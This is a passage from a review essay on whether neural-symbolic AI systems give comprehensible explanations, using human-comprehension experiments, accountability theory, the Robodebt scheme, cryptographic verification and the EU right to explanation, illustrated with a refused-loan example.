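Later reviews selected their papers in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Colelough and Regli (2025) covered 158 papers from across the field, of which 44 (28%) were about explainability and trustworthiness, and concluded that significant gaps remain in both. *Responsible Reasoning* kept only papers with enough technical detail or code to build the method. Of its roughly 24 neural-symbolic papers, 11 were about explainability. Much of the work it reviewed uses neural-symbolic methods to explain other AI systems, and less explains neural-symbolic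 systems themselves.

In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker selected 54 conference papers from 2021 and 2022 whose main motivation was trustworthiness. All but two focused on interpretability, yet they name only five that include user studies, and more than 90% apparently had none. The five studies follow no common standard. Michel--Delétie and Sarker add that papers rarely assess whether an explanation matches how the system actually reached its decision. Researchers may test explanations with users more often now.

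Despite these findings, Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still call the neuro-symbolic approach the most promising path for applications that require explainability.

### A reading test for logic programs

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules, but people need not be able to follow them. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

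Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned Michie's highest standard into an experiment. They based it on school reading tests, in which children answer questions about a text they have read. They define the comprehensibility of a logic program as the average accuracy with which people from a given group classify new cases after briefly studying the program. The same program can therefore be comprehensible to programmers but not to other people.

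One example is a program with three rules and two unexplained names, p and p1. Two rules make p1 true of a pair of people if the first is the father or mother of the second. The other rule makes p true of a pair if p1 is true of the first person and a third person, and also of that third person and the second.

Suppose that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. Then p(John, Harry) is true, because p means "grandparent" and p1 means "parent". A reader has to work out these meanings because the names p and p1 are not descriptive.

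Names like p1 appear when a learning program invents a helpful concept, a step called predicate invention. Such concepts can shorten a program considerably. Without p1, the definition of "grandparent" needs four rules, one for each combination of father and mother. The definition of "great-great-grandparent" would need 16 rules with four conditions each, whereas a program with p1 still needs only three rules. However, readers must work out what the invented symbol means before they can understand the program.

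The first of the two experiments compared programs with and without invented predicates. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained anonymous symbols. A count of rules and conditions does not capture the second factor, because the count is the same whether a condition is called "parent" or "p1". This is a particular problem for rules extracted from a network's hidden units, which have no names. But a familiar name helps only if it is correct. If a network has learned to output "red light" for pedestrians, for example, the name makes a false explanation easier to believe.

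For the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues chose Metagol, a program that learns logical definitions from examples. Participants could not work out a relational concept from the examples alone, but they could apply Metagol's definition correctly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

The result shows that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to use once someone states them. The experiment compared having a definition with having only examples, so it doesn't show that logic is the best way to state them. Metagol contains no neural network, and its definition is exactly what it learned, so the experiment avoided the problems of fidelity and misnamed concepts that arise when rules describe a trained network.

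### When explanations help and when they harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a correct explanation can make people perform worse. They define the effect of an explanation as a difference:

effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people choose correctly in 70% of new cases after studying examples alone and in 60% after also studying an explanation, the effect is −10 percentage points and the explanation is harmful.

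The main test used the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying cells, and a player wins by occupying three cells on the same island or three with the same resource. Participants were shown a position and had to choose between two highlighted moves. Some had also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules learned by a program called MIPlain.

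MIPlain's rules use the idea of a pair, which in noughts and crosses means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In plain English, they are:

- If you can win now, do so.
- To win with your next move but one, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win one move later than that, make exactly one pair, provided that after your opponent blocks it you can follow the previous rule.

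The middle rule works because an opponent without a pair can't win at once and can block only one of your two pairs. An earlier program, MIGO, learned an equally correct strategy without the concept of a pair. In its version of the rule, you make a move after which your opponent can neither win immediately nor stop you from winning on your next turn. This is short and uses only familiar notions, but to apply it you have to imagine every reply. With five free cells and two candidate moves, there are up to 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 continuations. With MIPlain's rule, you only have to count pairs on two boards.

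Ai and colleagues combine these factors into a "cognitive window". An explanation falls inside the window if its theory is simple enough to learn and easy enough to apply. In their experiments, people who learned with a theory inside the window did significantly better than people who learned unaided, and people who learned with a theory outside it did significantly worse than the unaided group. A plausible reason for the worse results is that a difficult rule uses up attention people would otherwise have given to the position in front of them.

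*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) conjectures two limits on when explanations help people. The first is that an explanation does harm if learning it requires searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage. The second is that an explanation brings no benefit if applying it takes at least as much mental effort as a solution that uses less additional knowledge. The supporting experiments used simple games in which every rule was correct and every position was clear, so they don't show how people cope with rules that have exceptions.

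When we judge extracted rules, we should also consider how hard they are to apply. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure the complexity of a rule such as "at least 5 of 13 conditions" by its length when written out in full. But a person can apply the rule by checking 13 conditions and counting to five. Counting is a shortcut, like the pairs in the Island Game. The measure therefore overstates how hard the rule is to use for a reader who knows what the conditions mean.

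### From formulas to explanations

According to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people crafted the explanations in the Island Game experiments by hand from the learned programs, so participants did not have to read logic. Participants also saw the explanations next to an example position, which probably helped, since earlier psychological studies found that learners often can't use verbal information without the problem it refers to. The measured benefit therefore comes from both the rules and the researchers' work translating and illustrating them.

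A language model could in principle do this work automatically. The 2025 study tested such explanations by measuring how well people performed, and concluded that the explanations "do not yet suffice" to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing which examples to ask about. Newer models may write better explanations, but fluent text alone is not evidence that they do.

The format matters even when people receive rules without a translation. Muggleton and colleagues review several earlier experiments on this:

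| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allahyari and Lavesson, 2011 | Decision trees and rules | People rated the trees as more understandable |
| Huysmans and colleagues, 2011 | Decision tables and other formats | People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2016 | Separate rules and an ordered list of rules | People described the categories three times as accurately with separate rules |

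The last comparison makes sense given how the formats work. In an ordered list, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does, so a reader must keep the first four rules in mind to interpret the fifth. Separate rules can be read one at a time. Both formats are logical and can describe the same categories, so the large difference between them can't come from logic itself.

People gave ratings in the 2011 study of trees and rules, while the other two studies tested what people could do. The difference matters because people may feel they understand an explanation without being able to use it.

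### Lipton and Rudin

The computer scientists Zachary Lipton and Cynthia Rudin made two well-known arguments about interpretability that seem to conflict. In 2016 Lipton argued that no type of model is inherently interpretable, because a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. In 2019 Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

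The history of symbolic AI supports Lipton's view. Early programs learned decision trees for chess endgames from carefully chosen features of the board, but the trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. The designers of a later system limited each definition to about seven rules, based on a supposed limit of short-term memory. In 1983 William Clancey questioned whether if-then rules like those in the medical program MYCIN were adequate when someone other than their author had to change them or teach from them. Muggleton and colleagues warn that a computer-generated formal proof may also be far from an explanation that people find meaningful, which limits the advantage that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb see in tracing a conclusion through its proof.

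Rudin's main concern, as Michel--Délétie and Sarker report it, is that an explanation added afterwards may not reflect how the system works and can therefore mislead. Extracted rules can have this fault even when their fidelity is perfect, because they may give the same answers as the system for different reasons. Gilpin and colleagues consider explanations added afterwards acceptable if users know their limitations.

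The two arguments are compatible. If a system computes its answers from 10,000 written rules, those rules explain its answers accurately, but nobody can take them all in. A three-line summary of a neural network may be easy to understand but wrong. A good explanation must be accurate and comprehensible, and putting it in logical form guarantees neither. In DeepProbLog, the rule for addition meets both requirements because it is short and the system uses it. But the neural network that recognises the digits is still a black box, so Rudin's argument favours only the logical part of the system.

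Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. Michel--Delétie and Sarker agree that there is no systematic trade-off, and note that many of the papers they reviewed claim the best results so far on their tasks, though these claims are self-reported. They also caution that neural-symbolic systems "are not always interpretable".

The experiments with people support the conclusion that people can understand and use a logical theory if it is short, uses familiar concepts and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem unaided. This is narrower than the 2019 claim or Rudin's recommendation. The experiments used artificial tasks such as the Island Game and measured whether people could apply a correct rule, but in a high-stakes decision a person also has to notice when the system is wrong.

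Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite studies of people working with AI in which explanations helped novices but not necessarily experts, and in which people who received explanations decided faster but less accurately. They also warn that even explanations of little use can make people accept a system more readily and rely on it too much. A comprehension test that uses only correct rules can't detect this overreliance, because participants who trust every rule will score well.

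## What accountability requires beyond explanation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper from the study of government, defines accountability precisely enough to test the 2019 survey's claim. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a journalist, a court, an audit office or a parliament.

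For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely offering information. A consequence can be a fine, a reversed decision or a ruined reputation, and it doesn't have to come from the forum. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't impose penalties, but they can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to AI. They treat accountability as answerability and ask, among other things, who answers, to whom, for what conduct, by which standards and with what consequences. A bank, for instance, may have to answer to the customer or a regulator for refusing a loan. The standards are lending and data protection law, and the bank may have to reverse the decision or pay a fine.

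In this example, the bank is answerable for the decision and has to explain or justify the software. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* uses a definition taken from Wieringa, in which *algorithmic accountability* is an accountability relationship where the explanation or justification concerns an algorithmic system. "Accountable AI" is therefore best read as shorthand for AI whose makers and users can be held to account.

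### Explanation, transparency and liability

An explanation supplies one part of this relationship. A bank could publish all its lending rules without anyone being responsible for examining them or able to make the bank change them. Bovens calls transparency a very important prerequisite for accountability but says it isn't enough, because it doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, similarly criticizes the debate about algorithms. She argues that the debate focuses on their opacity and so relies on too narrow an understanding of accountability, which she regards as a social practice that depends on actors, forums and shared norms.

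Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. It can exist without any explanation, as when an insurer pays a claim and nobody asks what went wrong. Conversely, a minister may have to explain a failure to parliament and resign over it without owing anyone damages.

### A refused loan

Suppose Ana applies for a loan with a monthly repayment of €700 and uploads her payslip. A neural network reads her net monthly income from it. The system then applies rule 14 in the bank's written list, which is to refuse any loan whose monthly repayment exceeds 30% of that income. The payslip shows €2,410, which would allow a repayment of €723. But the network swaps two digits and reads €2,140, which allows only €642, so the system refuses the loan.

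The system can print a trace of this decision: income €2,140, limit €642, repayment €700, rule 14 applies, refuse. The trace answers some of the questions that Ana or a regulator might ask, but not others:

| Question | What the logical part shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule led to the refusal? | Rule 14, with the figures it used | Confidence that the record is genuine |
| What would have changed the result? | An income of at least €2,334 or a repayment of at most €642 | Nothing |
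| Did the network read the payslip correctly? | Only the figure it passed on | Someone who compares it with the payslip |
| Who chose the 30% limit, and why? | Nothing | A record of who approved the rule and their reasons |
| Who can reverse the refusal? | Nothing | An employee with the authority and time to do so |
| What happens if the bank keeps making this mistake? | Nothing | A regulator or court with powers over the bank |

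The logical part still helps with the third question, because it requires the network to pass on an income figure that Ana can recognise as wrong. A network that goes directly from the document to a decision may produce no such figure. But the check works only because Ana knows her income. If the rule used a concept such as "stable employment", she would have nothing definite to compare the network's output with, and a network trained only on past decisions might use that output to represent something else, as in a reasoning shortcut.

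The choice of semantics also affects the trace. Suppose the network gives €2,140 a probability of 0.6 and €2,410 a probability of 0.4. A system that keeps only the most probable reading, as NeuroLog does when it answers, would produce the trace above and hide the doubt. A probabilistic system like DeepProbLog would report a probability of 0.6 for refusal. Its explanation is harder to follow because it covers both readings, but it shows that the bank refused a customer on a doubtful reading without checking the document, which the bank should have to justify.

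If the rule was used only as a penalty during training, or if training has changed the weights that encoded it, the bank has no such trace to print. It could still show Ana rule 14, but that would describe what the bank intended to do rather than what it did.

A trace partly addresses d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's concern about human oversight, because it gives the supervisor something more definite to check than a bare score. The supervisor also needs permission to overrule the decision and enough time to look at the payslip, which a trace can't provide.

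### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that a simple rule may achieve little on its own. The government used the scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

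The method fails for anyone with an irregular income. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and receive benefits for the other half. They earn A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if they concealed A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights.

This rule requires only division by 26, and several people with relevant authority understood it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging had no proper legal basis without a change in the law. Members of an administrative tribunal later set aside individual debts for this reason. The department did not appeal, so the question did not reach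 a higher court through those cases, and the department kept using averaging against other people. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme.

In Bovens's terms, the forums existed and some passed judgement, but for years their judgements had no consequences for the scheme as a whole. One forum also did not get truthful answers. Neither problem arose because the rule was unclear.

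Robodebt is an imperfect test of the 2019 claim. It used no neural network. Its letters to welfare recipients also didn't properly explain the averaging, so a better explanation might have led more people to challenge their debts sooner. But the officials and tribunal members understood the method, and their understanding wasn't enough to stop the scheme.

### Checking a decision without reading the model

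If a readable rule isn't sufficient for accountability, it may still be necessary. Joshua Kroll and six colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that it is not, at least for one important purpose. They wanted to let outsiders verify that an organisation had applied the same procedure to everyone, even when it had good reasons to keep the procedure secret. Applied to the bank, their method works roughly as follows:

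1. Before it makes any decisions, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its program. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the program but that the bank can't later match to a different one.
2. For each applicant, the bank makes a similar commitment to the data it used.
3. With the decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the committed program produces this result from the committed data. The proof reveals neither the program nor the data.
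4. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof by computer. If there is a dispute, a court can order the bank to reveal the program and test whether it matches the commitment.

This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. It rules out a bank inventing a reason afterwards or quietly applying a stricter rule to some customers. The proof is about a computation, so the program could in principle be a neural network that nobody can interpret, although proofs about large networks require a great deal of computing.

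Ana's refusal would pass this test, since the network did produce the figure €2,140 and the rule did lead from that figure to the refusal. A program that consistently discriminated against one group would also pass. The method therefore verifies what the bank did but doesn't justify it, and Bovens's definition requires both. A rule trace, by contrast, is easy to read but also easy to forge. The bank could combine the two methods by committing to its rules in advance and attaching to each trace a proof that it is genuine.

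Forums can also act without a proof or a readable model. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system for detecting possible welfare fraud, although the government had not disclosed its risk model. The court counted the secrecy against the government because no one could verify how the system worked. A forum with enough power can thus treat a missing explanation as a reason for judgement. However, such a judgement is a poor substitute for an answer to someone who wants to know why a bank refused them.

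### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people such a right in some circumstances. The most informative case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her as too great a risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, to explain the logic behind it. Dun & Bradstreet objected that this was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet, noting that it had told CK little beyond her score and the fact that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

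CK's victory had no immediate effect because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. The company had given her no further information. When she went to court again, the judges found clear indications that the explanation was also untrue. The score she had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month.

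The Austrian judges asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her check that this was accurate, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The last requirement resembles the test Kroll and colleagues proposed, since it would show whether the company treated her like everyone else, but it would also involve other people's data.

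In February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian ruling, the Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It based the right largely on its purpose, which is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming the information contains trade secrets must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

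This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds another for some decisions in which people may also take part. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone can ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

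The new right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right of this kind, so in AlgoSoc's reading it matters only if the GDPR gives the person no right to an explanation. The decision to refuse Ana was fully automatic, which brings it under the GDPR. If a bank employee had made the decision after considering the system's recommendation, Ana might need Article 86.

It is uncertain when she could first rely on Article 86. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products to 2 August 2028. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list the chapter containing Article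 86 among the postponed parts, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the section that determines which systems are high-risk was postponed, so a bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027. A customer could reply that the Act already lists credit assessment by name and that the legislators chose not to move this article's date. The GDPR right continues to apply in the meantime.

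### Would a rule trace be enough?

The Court has not ruled on a neural-symbolic system, but its reasoning indicates fairly clearly what kind of explanation would suffice. A complete log of every inference or a trace through hundreds of rules would probably fail, for the same reason as a description of every step. A short statement in ordinary language would have a much better chance: "We read your monthly income as €2,140. We refuse loans whose repayment exceeds 30% of income. Your repayment would be €700, and your limit is €642." Ana could understand this, notice the mistake and contest the decision. Someone still has to turn the trace into such a statement, and evidence from readers suggests that the wording can matter as much as the logic.

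The words "actually applied" are a greater obstacle for rules extracted from a network after training. Some of the extracted rules described earlier agree with part of a network on 98.7% of inputs. If a bank's rules agreed with its network's decisions to the same extent, they would give a different decision from the network for 130 of every 10,000 applicants. Even when the decisions matched, the network might have reached them differently. A bank that presented the extracted rules as its procedure could be repeating Dun & Bradstreet's mistake. Rules that compute the decision don't have this problem.

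For an explanation under Article 86, the trace would supply the main elements of the decision, but the bank would have to describe the AI system's role, for instance whether an employee reviewed the figures and how often employees depart from the system's recommendations. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 requires them to be "clear and meaningful" but doesn't mention challenging the decision, whereas the GDPR expressly gives people the right to contest a fully automated decision and to have a human intervene.

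### Rules that people can change

The best argument for neural-symbolic systems is that they can make objections easier to act on. Chiatti and colleagues stress that a system must give users explanations and also accept knowledge from them. If explicit rules compute the decision, Ana can dispute rule 14 without disputing the rest of the bank's policy. The bank can then correct that rule, record who approved the change and when, and keep the old version so that an auditor can reconstruct earlier decisions.

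Explicit rules also make it easier to help people who never complained. Suppose a court decides that the bank must compare repayments with a household's income instead of the applicant's alone. If the bank has stored the figures its network read, it can apply the new rule to last year's 5,000 refusals and find, say, 400 that should have been approved. The bank would have to retrain a network trained directly on past decisions, and could not easily separate the effect of the ruling from other changes in the network's behaviour. Even Robodebt offers some support for this argument, because its faulty rule was explicit and the government, once it gave in, could identify the debts that rested on averaged income and undertake to refund them.

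This advantage has limits. If the network never extracted the partner's income from the documents, the bank has to process them again. Changing one rule may also affect conclusions that depend on other rules, especially in a logic where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. An auditor can't rule out the influence of nationality just because the rules don't mention it, since the network's estimate of "stable employment" may depend on it.

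The advantage also comes from having explicit rules at the point of decision, which doesn't require neural-symbolic learning. A bank could connect an ordinary document reader to a set of rules and keep the same records. Chiatti and colleagues say that industry has been building such systems for a decade, largely independently of academic research, and that engineers use them to impose strict symbolic controls on neural components. Neural-symbolic training may help the network and the rules work together, for example when there are no labels for the network's intermediate outputs. But letting training change the rules makes a system less accountable, unless someone extracts and approves the changed rules before the bank uses them.

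Published evidence that these benefits occur in practice is thin. The 2026 article by Chiatti and colleagues discusses industrial systems in general terms and identifies assurances as the hardest of its four dimensions for them. It names no deployed system in which a customer, auditor or regulator used the rules to get a decision changed. The 2019 survey by d'Avila Garcez and colleagues mentions an earlier system that learned to reason about people's driving skills and from which researchers could extract rules over time. Assessing driving skills is closer to a decision that someone might want to dispute, but the survey doesn't report that any driver saw the rules or challenged an assessment.

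Researchers could test this directly by giving applicants a mixture of correct and incorrect refusals, some with a rule trace and some with only a score, and letting them appeal to staff who can reverse decisions. The important measures would be how many incorrect refusals the staff reversed, how many correct ones they reversed, and whether the bank then fixed the cause of the incorrect ones for other customers.
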